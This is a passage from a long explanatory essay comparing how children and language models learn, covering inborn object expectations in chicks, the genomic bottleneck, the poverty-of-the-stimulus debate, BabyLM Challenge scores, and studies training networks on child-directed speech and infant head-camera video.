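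Eight chicks is a small number, but each faced many trials and they all behaved the same way. It is less clear what the chicks know. A rule such as "go to whatever last covered the object" would produce the same choices without any idea that the object still exists. But the chicks from the teleporting world could not have learned that rule from the movements of hidden objects, because those movements contradicted it. The rule, or the expectation behind it, must have been in place very early and resisted change.

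Experience still matters for other parts of a chick's vision. Wood and colleagues point out that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about later do badly at finding hidden ones. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. A chick's expectations about objects seem to need some ordinary visual experience to develop, even if they resist certain kinds of contrary evidence.

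Wood and colleagues suggest that the brain learns to expect objects to persist by practising before birth, when it has not yet seen any. Waves of activity sweep across the retina long before the eyes open. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Many synapses strengthen when one cell fires just before the other, so the developing brain could learn from these waves to link what it sees at one moment with what it sees nearby a moment later. In simulations, networks that combine such waves with this learning rule develop useful starting points for vision. If learning then slows or stops in part of the visual system, the early expectation could become hard to change. Spelke makes a similar suggestion about human infants.

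On this account, a chick hatches with knowledge it has learned from signals its own brain produced. An engineer could imitate this by training an ordinary network on artificial waves before any real images.

### What a genome can hold

People who think the comparison between children and language models is unfair sometimes argue that evolution was our pretraining, because a baby inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. The size of the genome limits how much a baby can inherit this way.

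The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. There are four possible pairs at each position, so each one can store two bits:

3.2 billion × 2 = 6.4 billion bits, or about 800 megabytes

An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Even if the whole genome described only the brain, it would have one bit for every 15,600 synapses. Naming which of roughly 86 billion nerve cells a synapse leads to takes 37 bits, so a full wiring list would fill nearly 600,000 genomes.

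A copy of a language model inherits every weight set in pretraining. A model with 27 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits a weight. That is nearly 70 times the size of the human genome, so a child cannot inherit its ancestors' knowledge in that form. In this respect, evolution is more like engineers' search for a good architecture, objective and learning rule than like the pretraining that follows.

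The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different lesson from the same limit on the genome's size. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) explains his argument that animals are born with strong inductive biases that guide their learning. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, a limit Zador called the genomic bottleneck, so it must hold compact rules for producing them. He thought the limit might even be useful, because such rules would have to capture what many situations have in common.

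Researchers have tested the idea by having a small "genomic" network generate all the weights of a larger one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a method that copies the way growing nerve cells use chemical labels to find their partners. Each unit in the large network has a label, and the small network takes the labels of two units and gives the strength of the connection between them. Suppose the large network connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others, which makes a million weights. Labels of 10 bits are enough to tell 1,000 units apart, so a small network with 20 inputs for the two labels, 30 units in the middle and one output can set all million weights with only 630 connections of its own. It can produce only patterns that follow from a fairly simple rule.

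A short set of rules can specify connections that already do something useful, at least for simple tasks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared networks whose weights came from a small generating network with networks trained directly. One task was to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The other was to remember a signal and say whether a later one matched it. The networks with generated weights did equally well, and they coped better than the directly trained ones as the tasks became harder and the networks larger.

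The human genome is too small to encode anything like a language model's store of facts, but babies could still be born with core knowledge. An expectation that objects persist could come from a short rule or from a few weeks of waves of activity in the retina before birth. Inborn rewards, such as a liking for faces or novelty, could be just as compact. So could an architectural feature that engineers have not discovered, since the basic design of a transformer fits into a few pages of code. We can't tell from the genome's size which of these babies have.

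Core knowledge may help explain why a baby learns about objects faster than a network with random weights, but Spelke's comparisons with other animals suggest a limit to what it explains. If chicks and rats share much of this knowledge, it can't be enough for learning a language, because a chick raised around people talking would never learn to speak. Children must have something more that lets them learn a language from 20 million words.

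## Do children have a built-in bias for grammar?

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks children have, and chicks lack, an inborn set of constraints on what a grammar can be, which he calls Universal Grammar. A child who could consider only grammars that fit these constraints would have far fewer to rule out, and so would need fewer sentences to find the one people around them use. This could explain part of the data gap for language, but not for learning about the physical world.

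Chomsky's main argument is called the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children who grow up with the same language learn much the same one. He argues that something in the child must therefore narrow the choice.

### Two rules for asking a question

English yes-no questions are the standard example. A child hears that "The dog is hungry" goes with "Is the dog hungry?", and "The girl can swim" with "Can the girl swim?" At least two rules would produce these questions:

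- Linear rule: find the first auxiliary (a word such as "is" or "can") and move it to the front.
- Structural rule: find the auxiliary of the main clause and move it to the front.

The rules give different results only when another auxiliary comes before the main one, as in "The dog that is barking is hungry". The linear rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while the structural rule produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child can follow the linear rule using only word order, but has to treat "the dog that is barking" as a single unit to follow the structural rule.

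In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions. An adult would say, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children made many mistakes, often using the auxiliary twice ("Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"), but none made the error that the linear rule predicts. Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine later found a few errors of this kind in children's questions with "can", so the preference for structure is strong but perhaps not absolute.

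The argument also requires that children rarely hear sentences that would rule out the linear rule. Julie Legate and Charles Yang searched transcripts of adults talking to a girl called Nina. Among more than 20,000 questions, they found no yes-no questions that conflict with the rule, but they found 14 other questions that do, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" That is about one question in 1,500. Legate and Yang thought this was too few to explain why children use the correct rule so early, though nobody knows how many a child needs.

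Children may not need decisive questions, because other sentences provide indirect evidence. Suppose a child has met five kinds of noun phrase, from "the dog" to "the dog that is barking", and that each can come before or after a verb. A grammar that treats the noun phrase as a unit needs six rules, five to build noun phrases and one to put a noun phrase on each side of a verb, while a grammar that lists whole sequences of words needs 5 × 5 = 25 patterns. A learner who favours compact grammars will choose the six-rule grammar without having heard any questions, and will then have the units that the structural rule uses.

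Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier turned this idea into a working model. They used Bayes' rule to compare grammars on speech addressed to one child, weighing how simple each grammar was against how well it fitted the sentences. A grammar with phrases inside phrases scored best, and it could handle the decisive questions even though the data contained none. The researchers had supplied both kinds of grammar, so the model did not have to derive the idea of a phrase. Their result suggests that a child needs to be able to represent phrases and to favour simple explanations, and neither ability has to be specific to language.

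### Children who make up a grammar

Some deaf children get almost no language input, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them knows a sign language. These children usually develop gestures, called home sign, to communicate with their families.

Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues filmed home signers in the United States and Taiwan. The children pointed and mimed as hearing children do, but they also joined gestures into short sentences with a fairly consistent order. They usually indicated the thing acted on before the action, for instance pointing at a jar and then making a twisting movement. They were also consistent about what they left out. When describing a mouse eating cheese, a child tended to mention the cheese and omit the mouse, but when describing a mouse running, the child tended to include the mouse.

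The children don't seem to have learned these patterns from their parents' gestures. In 1998, Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four American and four Chinese home signers with their mothers. The mothers mostly made one gesture at a time while they talked. The structure of the American and Chinese children's gestures was closer to each other's than to that of their own mothers' gestures.

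Home sign remains much simpler than a full language. In Nicaragua, deaf people had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when a new school in Managua brought dozens of deaf children together, and soon hundreds. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. The children pooled their home signs in the playground and on the bus, and a shared sign language began to form. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s learned it from the older ones and changed it.

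Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola found that one of these changes was in how signers used space. A signer who had arrived young, in the later years, could sign "see" and "pay" in the same place, off to one side, to show that the same man was seen and paid. The first group of children also moved their signs around, but the location did not reliably carry this meaning. So the later children had learned a rule that the people they learned from did not consistently follow.

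Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek found a second change when they asked signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear, gesturing as they spoke Spanish, showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, and so did most signers from the first group. Signers from the later groups usually made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Separate signs look less like the event, but people can reuse them, for example to describe something rolling uphill.

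These cases are better evidence for inborn bias than the question rule, because the children added structure that was missing from what they saw. But a general habit of breaking experience into reusable parts might explain why they used separate signs for rolling and descending, and a wish to avoid confusion might explain their use of space. The children also needed other signers to develop a full language. A home signer alone with a hearing family does not develop one, and in Managua it took successive groups of children, each building on what the previous group had made.

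### What language models can tell linguists

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2025 that language models can help explain how people learn and use language. One of the most hostile of the many replies was *Large language models are not about natural language*, by Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and colleagues (2025). They regard a language model as a probabilistic analysis of strings of words. Human language, in their view, depends on an internal system that builds nested structures of thought, which people may or may not put into words. They argue that a model needs an enormous amount of training, whereas a child can build such structures without relevant input. Children also pass through stages in which they use constructions that the adults around them don't, and Bolhuis and colleagues see nothing similar in a model's training.

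Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer the critics in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* by arguing that you can't infer what a system can represent from what it trains on. Children learn speech from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Probability and structure are also compatible, since linguists have long used grammars that attach a probability to each rule for building a phrase. Researchers have examined language models internally, altered parts of them to see what changes, and found that they represent phrases within phrases. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the models' grammatical analyses are sometimes wrong and don't always generalise as a person's would.

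The most concrete disagreement is about "impossible languages", invented languages whose rules depend on counting words, such as forming a negative by putting "no" after the third word. No known human language works this way. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that children cannot learn such patterns, while language models learn them as readily as real languages. They conclude that we can learn nothing about children from the models.

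A 2024 study by Julie Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and others found that a language model learned English better than every impossible variant they tried. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the model did worst on a version with the words shuffled at random, which is not a language, and that differences on the other versions were small. They also cite two studies in which models learned backward text about as well as normal text. Futrell and Mahowald point out that people are not clearly different from models in this respect, since adults in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment because a brain network that includes Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Both descriptions can be true, because adults may learn such rules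 by other means, as they would solve a puzzle. The experiment is not direct evidence about toddlers.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about what an inborn bias would be like. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition look for hard limits, which make some grammars impossible for a child to learn. Futrell and Mahowald expect soft ones, which make some grammars less likely until the evidence favours them, and which may come from general features of memory or learning. They allow that children may have inborn biases, even ones specific to language, but argue that the success of general-purpose networks makes hard, purely grammatical limits unnecessary. That claim is reasonable for networks trained on trillions of words, but whether it holds for children depends on what networks can do with far fewer.

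### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, the competition that changed Abram Demski's mind about transformers, was set up to find out. Under the current rules, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), entrants train a network on at most 10 million words in one track or 100 million in the other, which is in the range of what a child hears. The organisers supply transcripts of conversations with children, film subtitles, children's stories, adult dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text.

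Since 2025, the contest has let networks go through their full allowance of text at most ten times. Earlier contests had no such limit, and the networks that used more computation tended to win. Choshen and colleagues think that seeing every sentence hundreds of times is unlike anything in a child's life.

The main test of grammar is BLiMP, on which the Pythia models scored 74% and 81% after training on 230 billion words. It contains 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, covering 12 areas of grammar. The sentences in a pair share a meaning, which matters because a sentence's probability depends heavily on what it means.

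*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects scores from earlier contests. For the 2026 contest, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores of ten leading entries in the smaller track as of 8 September, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best score in the larger track as of 6 May.

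| Network | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa (2021, outside the contest) | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 81% | 86% |
| 2025 winners on language tasks | 71% | 77% |
| Best of the 2026 scores above | 73% | 81% |

Guessing would score 50%. Individual people give the expected answer close to 90% of the time, and a group's combined answers match it 96% of the time. The best recent score for a model trained on 10 million words is a little over halfway between guessing and an individual adult's score.

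The limit on repetition probably explains most of the fall in 2025, so the lower scores don't mean that the networks got worse. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers trained as a baseline for the smaller track, scored 72%, nine points below the 2024 winner. A child may replay some experiences in memory or in sleep, but the networks with the higher scores could reread everything far more often.

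Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries in the larger track did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Llama, Meta's language model, with 70 billion weights. This is impressive for a network trained on so little text, but it also shows that BLiMP measures little of a large model's ability. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), six networks trained on 10 million words scored between 50% and 51% on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing would give 50%. Yang and colleagues' ten leading entries scored between 17% and 29% at keeping track of what is in a box as people move things in and out, where guessing among the five possible answers would give 20%.

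Charpentier and colleagues also tested whether networks choose the same past tense for invented verbs as people do, such as "veeded" or "ved". The networks did not improve at this over the first 10 to 50 million words. English-speaking children can usually add the regular ending to an unfamiliar verb by the time they start school.

A good BLiMP score shows that a network has learned many regularities of English from a modest amount of text, with no grammar built in. It doesn't show that the network can hold a conversation or express an intended meaning. Some critics object that BLiMP compares pairs of sentences, while people can judge a sentence on its own. This objection seems weaker when the comparison is with young children, because they use language well before they can make explicit judgments about grammar, as Lupyan (2025) points out in *Large language models have learned to use language*.

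### Tests aimed at Chomsky's examples

Most BLiMP pairs concern common constructions, while the poverty of the stimulus argument is about rare ones. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues therefore tested the question rule itself in 2023. They trained networks on 9.6 million words of conversation with children, then trained them to form questions for which the linear and structural rules give the same result. On questions where the rules give different results, a transformer favoured the structural rule in only 26% of cases, and an LSTM, an older type of network, in 15%. Children who hear the same kind of input almost always follow the structural rule.

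Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested the same two networks on rarer patterns. English speakers accept "Which article did you file without reading?" but reject "Which article did you file the report without reading?" The transformer gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability in 31% of such pairs and the LSTM in 49%. On a related pattern with "and", the transformer did so in 69% of pairs and the LSTM in 21%.

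*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) extends the comparison to a set of constructions that linguists often cite, including yes-no questions and the limits on turning "want to" into "wanna". A GPT-2 network trained on text chosen to resemble a child's input scored 65% after 10 million words and 69% after 50 million. On forming questions, it did little better than guessing regardless of the amount of training text. Bazin and colleagues then added three biases to the training, two of them specific to language. These improved the networks' grammar in general but did not consistently help them learn the disputed constructions more efficiently.

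A third kind of test measures bias directly. Researchers give a network sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They then check which rule the network applies to new sentences. Scores run from −1, if it always applies the superficial rule, to 1, if it always applies the grammatical one. ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, scored −0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million, and most other entries that year scored below zero. When Alex Warstadt and colleagues devised the test in 2020, they found that a standard network came to favour grammatical rules only after about 30 billion words. A network can therefore acquire this bias from text, though from hundreds of times more words than a person hears while growing up.

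Architecture is not necessarily the obstacle. Futrell and Mahowald cite work by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues on an artificial set of sentences from which earlier networks had learned the linear rule. Those networks had been trained only to turn statements into questions. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers to predict every word of both the statement and the question, and these learned the structural rule. Like Perfors and her colleagues, they explain this result by arguing that the structural grammar accounts for all the sentences more simply. But the artificial sentences were much tidier than speech to children, and Yedetore and colleagues also trained their networks to predict every word of their transcripts, yet those networks still favoured the linear rule.

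Bazin and colleagues conclude from such results that language models have not refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument. They are right about the networks trained so far. Researchers who call the argument dead are usually thinking of models trained on far more text than any child hears, and networks trained on about as much text as a child hears fail on the very constructions the argument is about. Bazin and colleagues also deny that these failures prove Chomsky right. A different network, or the same one with different text or training, might still succeed, which would show that learning without an inborn grammar is possible.

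Their review gives several reasons for caution about any comparison with children:

- Researchers do not agree on what child-like text is. The share of transcribed speech in the training sets ranges from none to all of it.
- Most networks reread their text three to ten times, and some of the early winners did so much more.
- The best scorers train partly or wholly by filling in hidden words with the words on both sides in view. GPT-2, which predicts only the next word, as someone listening must, scored 66% and 75% on BLiMP for the two contest sizes.

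Bazin and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that language models systematically favour superficial rules. ELC-BERT leaned slightly away from such rules after 100 million words, and Ahuja's networks leaned strongly away from them. Bazin and colleagues also give little weight to meaning. A toddler who hears "Is the dog that's barking hungry?" can see the dog barking and can tell that the speaker wants to know whether it is hungry. This gives the toddler evidence about which "is" has moved, which a network trained only on transcripts lacks. The models' failures could therefore come from lacking either a built-in bias or this kind of information.

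### Installing a bias without writing a grammar

If children have an inborn bias for grammar, giving a network a similar one should reduce the text it needs. For decades, researchers who wanted to build in grammar had to write the rules by hand. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths found a way to put the bias in a network's starting weights instead.

McCoy and Griffiths began with a Bayesian learner, a program with an explicit preference for simple languages made from a few basic operations, such as joining, repeating and nesting. In one such language, which includes the strings "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb", every "a" has a matching "b". They drew thousands of small languages from this preference, with simpler ones appearing more often. A network then tried to learn one of them from a few examples, and they measured its errors on new strings. They discarded what the network had learned and adjusted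 its starting weights so that it would make fewer errors after the same training. After thousands of rounds, the starting weights were suited to learning that whole family of languages.

The finished network could learn a new artificial language from few examples, roughly as well as the Bayesian learner, while an identical network with random starting weights needed far more. Unlike the Bayesian learner, it could also train on millions of words of real speech to children, but its advantage there was smaller. It predicted English only slightly better than the network that started from random weights, and made somewhat better grammatical choices. A bias towards nested patterns evidently helps most with languages that consist almost entirely of them.

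A simpler method is to train a network on something other than language first. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-2 networks on artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences or cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes in steps, where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. To predict the next row, a network has to work out the hidden rule. The researchers then replaced the part of each network that stores individual symbols, so that no vocabulary could carry over, and continued training on English, Dutch and Chinese text.

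Training first on music, artificial grammars or the simpler cellular automata helped most. In the best cases, the networks matched an ordinary network's final prediction penalty with about 60% as many tokens, including those from the first stage. Their weights also changed less during language training, as if they had started closer to values suited to language. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues also trained networks on non-language data first and found that language training then converged 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

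It is unclear whether the gain reflects a bias for grammar. Veitsman and colleagues took the rules of their artificial grammars from a collection of analysed English sentences, yet piano music helped about as much. Even protein sequences and random numbers helped a little. Lower prediction penalties did not consistently improve scores on tests of grammar and understanding. Extra English text in the first stage helped far more than any of the substitutes.

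These savings are small beside the data gap, which *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts at three or four orders of magnitude. A network that needs 60% of the tokens is 1.67 times as efficient. Closing even a thousandfold gap would take 14 separate improvements of that size, each multiplying the effect of the others:

(1 ÷ 0.6)¹⁴ ≈ 1,300

For grammar alone, better design has achieved more. ELC-BERT scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, the same score MiniBERTa reached with 100 million. One of ELC-BERT's changes was architectural in the narrow sense, since each layer uses a weighted mixture of all the earlier layers instead of mainly the one before. But the two networks trained on different text, and ELC-BERT competed before the limit on repeating training text, so the new connections may explain only part of the improvement.

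## Is the input children receive better for learning?

Giving a network a bias before it reads any English reduces the amount of text it needs, but not nearly enough to close the data gap. Children's advantage might instead come from what they hear. Parents speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences, often about something the child can see, and they react to what the child says and does. A language model gets trillions of words of web pages in no helpful order. If children's input is much better for learning, an ordinary network should also learn quickly from it.

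Researchers have tested this by recording children's lives and training networks on the recordings, which lets them study the wording and order of the input and the link between words and sights. But a recording can't respond to what the network does, so the evidence about parents' reactions comes from experiments with infants.

### Simple sentences, from easy to hard

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained copies of GPT-2 on three kinds of text, using about 24.5 million words of each. They tested grammar with simple pairs of sentences, where guessing would score 50%. They also measured how closely the networks' ratings of similarity in meaning between words matched people's ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

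| Training text | Grammar | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children, mostly aged two to five | 77.8% | 0.24 |
| Conversations with children invented by GPT-4 | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| BabyLM mixture of speech, stories and simple articles | 81.8% | 0.42 |

The researchers also changed the order of the conversations. If easy talk prepares a learner for harder talk, it should help to start with the youngest children's conversations and finish with the oldest. Networks trained on the real conversations in that order scored 73.5% on grammar, compared with 74.2% for the reverse order and 74.8% for a random one. It evidently helps a little if each sentence follows from the one before, since scrambling the sentences within each conversation did some harm, mainly to word meaning, where the score fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

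Feng, Goodman and Frank concluded that children outperform networks because they learn more efficiently, not because they get better data. The evidence strongly supports that conclusion for text alone. If speech to children were thousands of times better than ordinary text, the network trained on it should have been far ahead, but it came last. Its low score for word meaning is weaker evidence, because the ratings came from adults and cover many words that people seldom say to a three-year-old.

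Other comparisons had similar results. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) cites studies in English, French and German in which networks trained on child-directed speech did worse than networks trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues note that the winner of the 10-million-word track in the 2025 BabyLM Challenge used no child-directed speech.

Speech to children could still help with particular skills. An earlier study suggested that it is especially good for learning what verbs mean. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained networks on speech to children, speech between adults, or one of two kinds of writing. They tested whether the networks preferred a sentence with the right verb, such as "sit out here by me", to one with a poor substitute, such as "try out here by me". They then shuffled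 the words within every training sentence, which destroyed most of the grammar. All the networks got worse at choosing verbs, but shuffling harmed those trained on either kind of speech less than those trained on writing.

The advantage therefore seems to come from speech in general. Sentences averaged 4.6 words in speech to children, 9.3 in speech between adults and about 20 in writing, so shuffling also had less to disrupt in speech. Padovani and colleagues cite a 2024 reassessment that found the evidence for benefits from child-directed speech mostly concerns features such as melody and rhythm, which transcripts leave out.

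### What one family's talk is worth

A large archive of transcripts could hide big differences between homes. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues looked for such differences using BabyView, a collection of home videos from cameras worn by young children. They trained one network on the talk from all 20 families, others on smaller mixtures, and a separate one on each family's talk. Each family supplied between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens.

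A GPT-2 network trained on a single family's talk scored 55% on grammar on average, while the one trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67%. Neither did better than guessing on everyday knowledge. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may contain too little about the wider world, and that books and outings could supply more.

They then measured 175 features of the transcripts to find which were associated with better networks. The most consistent was how strongly each word predicts the next. Others included the variety of grammatical patterns, how much the child spoke, and the number of exchanges in which the researchers could compare the meaning of the child's words with the caregiver's reply. These findings broadly fit what psychologists consider good input for children, but the evidence for them is weak. There were only 25 sets of transcripts, and some features, such as the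 number of words the child spoke, partly measure how much text the network received. Even the most consistent feature ranked in the top ten in only 9 of 36 analyses.

In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) removed the difference in quantity by taking samples of 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. They trained nine networks per child. Differences between children in the networks' grammar scores were small compared with the variation from sampling and repeated training. Each child's networks predicted talk from that child's home better than talk from other homes, but about 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the training text, such as names and household expressions. Training on 100,000 words mixed from more families made it easier to predict new talk from the whole group but did not clearly improve grammar.

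Feng and Frank also found that models usually learned grammar better from real talk than from invented conversations with two-year-olds, although they often learned word meaning better from the invented ones. This partly reverses the 2024 result, which used different transcripts and also included invented conversations with older children. The content of the input matters, but which input is better depends on the skill tested and the datasets compared. None of these differences is nearly large enough to explain why a child needs only a thousandth as much data as a model.

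### Pairing words with what a child sees

A transcript also omits what the child was looking at. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a system on the speech and images in 61 hours of video from a head camera. One child wore the camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the video covers about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

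One part of the system turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word end up close to the numbers for pictures of balls. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, because the learner finds a word's meaning by comparing many situations.

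The researchers then gave the system a word and four pictures. For 22 things that the child often saw, such as a crib and a car, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers paired the utterances with the wrong frames during training, the system's score dropped to 26.7%, so it had learned from words and sights occurring together.

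This result was encouraging for people who think simple association can start a vocabulary. But the system scored only 34.7% on 64 kinds of object in unfamiliar pictures, while CLIP scored over 99%. It had learned to recognise one child's surroundings much better than it had learned to apply the words elsewhere. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children. Networks learned some words from each child's video, though how well they learned varied by child.

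### How well speech matches the picture

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, May 2026), a larger study, produced a much less hopeful result. It used 863 hours of BabyView video and first measured how closely the speech matched the picture. The researchers used CLIP to score how similar each utterance was to the frame from the same moment, then shuffled the utterances and scored the new pairs. If people mostly talk about what is in view, the true pairs should score higher than the shuffled ones.

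Their alignment measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores:

alignment = ½ × D(*P*, *M*) + ½ × D(*Q*, *M*)

*P* and *Q* are the distributions of scores for true and shuffled pairs, and *M* is their average. D measures in bits how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if true and shuffled pairs have the same distribution of scores, and 1 if their scores never overlap.

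Alignment was 0.012 for infant video and 0.916 for captioned images. Suppose a pair could score only "high" or "low", and half of all pairs scored high. An alignment of 0.012 would then mean that 56% of true pairs and 44% of shuffled pairs scored high. For 0.916, the figures would be about 99% and 1%.

Lin and colleagues then trained two types of network on similar amounts of each kind of material. One learned to match pictures with words, much like the single-child system, and the other learned to produce the words that went with a picture. The test covered nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, and used vocabulary from each network's own training material. Guessing would score 50%.

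| Training material | Alignment | Matching network | Word-producing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned images | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Training on the infant video did not improve the networks' general language ability either. On text-only tests, the language part of the matching network scored 72.4% before it trained with pictures and 71.4% afterwards.

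Lin and colleagues conclude that current methods depend on closely matched words and pictures and can't make use of the looser connections in everyday life. The words a child hears match what the child sees far less closely than captions match their images, yet children learn well from them. That counts against the idea that children learn fast because speech closely matches what they see, and suggests that children and models differ as learners.

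The measure probably understates what a child could use. CLIP learned from web images and may not recognise a toy that fills half the frame. The measure also covers only the present moment, so "Where did the ball go?" counts as a poor match once the ball has rolled away. When Lin and colleagues used a second network as a check, infant video still scored far lower than captioned images (0.059 versus 0.969).

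But poor matching may be only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues deliberately assigned some captions to the wrong images. With half of the captions wrong, the matching network's score fell only from 66.5% to 64.6%. With three-quarters wrong, it was still 61.2%, well above the result for infant video. It dropped to chance only when all the captions were wrong. A network can evidently learn despite a lot of irrelevant speech if the remaining pairs are well matched and the pictures are easy to learn from.

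### Seeing well and choosing the right remarks

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, separated learning to see from learning words. They had 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children. In each experiment, they kept the vision part of the system fixed and trained only the connection between images and words.

When the vision part had already learned from 1.7 billion internet images, the system identified 60 common objects with 81.6% accuracy, choosing from four pictures each time. When that part had learned only from the children's video, the system did far worse, but still better than guessing. The gap remained when the test pictures came from the children's own cameras, so the style of the photographs alone can't explain it.

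Much of the difficulty with infant video is therefore in learning to see from it. Children might do this better because of their inborn visual machinery or because they learn from what they see in a different way. A new prediction task can greatly improve what a network with an old architecture learns from such video, as the Zero-shot World Model's results on depth and motion show.

Frank and colleagues also used a commercial AI model to find utterances that referred to something visible. The model picked out about 10% of them, though human checks suggested the true figure was around 16%. Some named the object, while others were remarks like "look at that!" Training on the selected tenth alone raised the score from 81.6% to 88.8%. Removing that tenth from the full collection lowered the score sharply, but removing an equal number of other utterances raised it slightly.

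A child who could tell which remarks to learn from might therefore need only a tenth as much speech for these nouns. Toddlers attend closely to what a speaker is referring to, and those who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. But they can't be relying mainly on seeing where people look or point, since blind children need only about 1.4 times as much language as sighted ones. A tenfold reduction in the speech needed for object names would also leave most of the data gap unexplained, and there is no comparable figure for verbs or grammar.

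Children and the network also improved at different rates over time. By their first birthday, children have been awake for about 4,000 hours, which is longer than the whole video collection, but their parents report that they know few of the test words. They then improve much faster than the network during their second year. The network, which learned by pairing words with sights, did not show the acceleration that Frank had found in children's vocabulary growth.

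### Live teachers and recorded ones

The remaining part of the hypothesis concerns responsive adults. Towards the end of their first year, babies become worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes an experiment in which Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave babies from English-speaking homes 12 sessions of Mandarin between the ages of 9 and 10 months. Babies who spent the sessions with Mandarin speakers could tell Mandarin sounds apart again afterwards. Those who got the same lessons from video or sound recordings could not.

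The paper also reports that infants learned words from the *Baby Einstein* videos only if a parent joined in. But recordings work for some other kinds of learning. Three weeks of daily videos restored 8- to 10-month-olds' ability to distinguish faces of another race, and 12-month-olds became sensitive to foreign musical rhythms again after hearing them on a CD at home. A live partner seems to matter more for learning speech than for learning faces or music.

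A live teacher differs from a video in many ways, including smell, eye contact and the ability to win back a baby's attention. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment by Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade that isolated the timing of replies. Mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with either a vowel sound or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. The babies began to use the pattern they heard, but babies who heard replies out of step with their own babbling did not.

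So at nine months, babies already learn from how people respond to them. But the experiment measured their babbling only over a short period and doesn't show how many fewer words they need to hear as a result.

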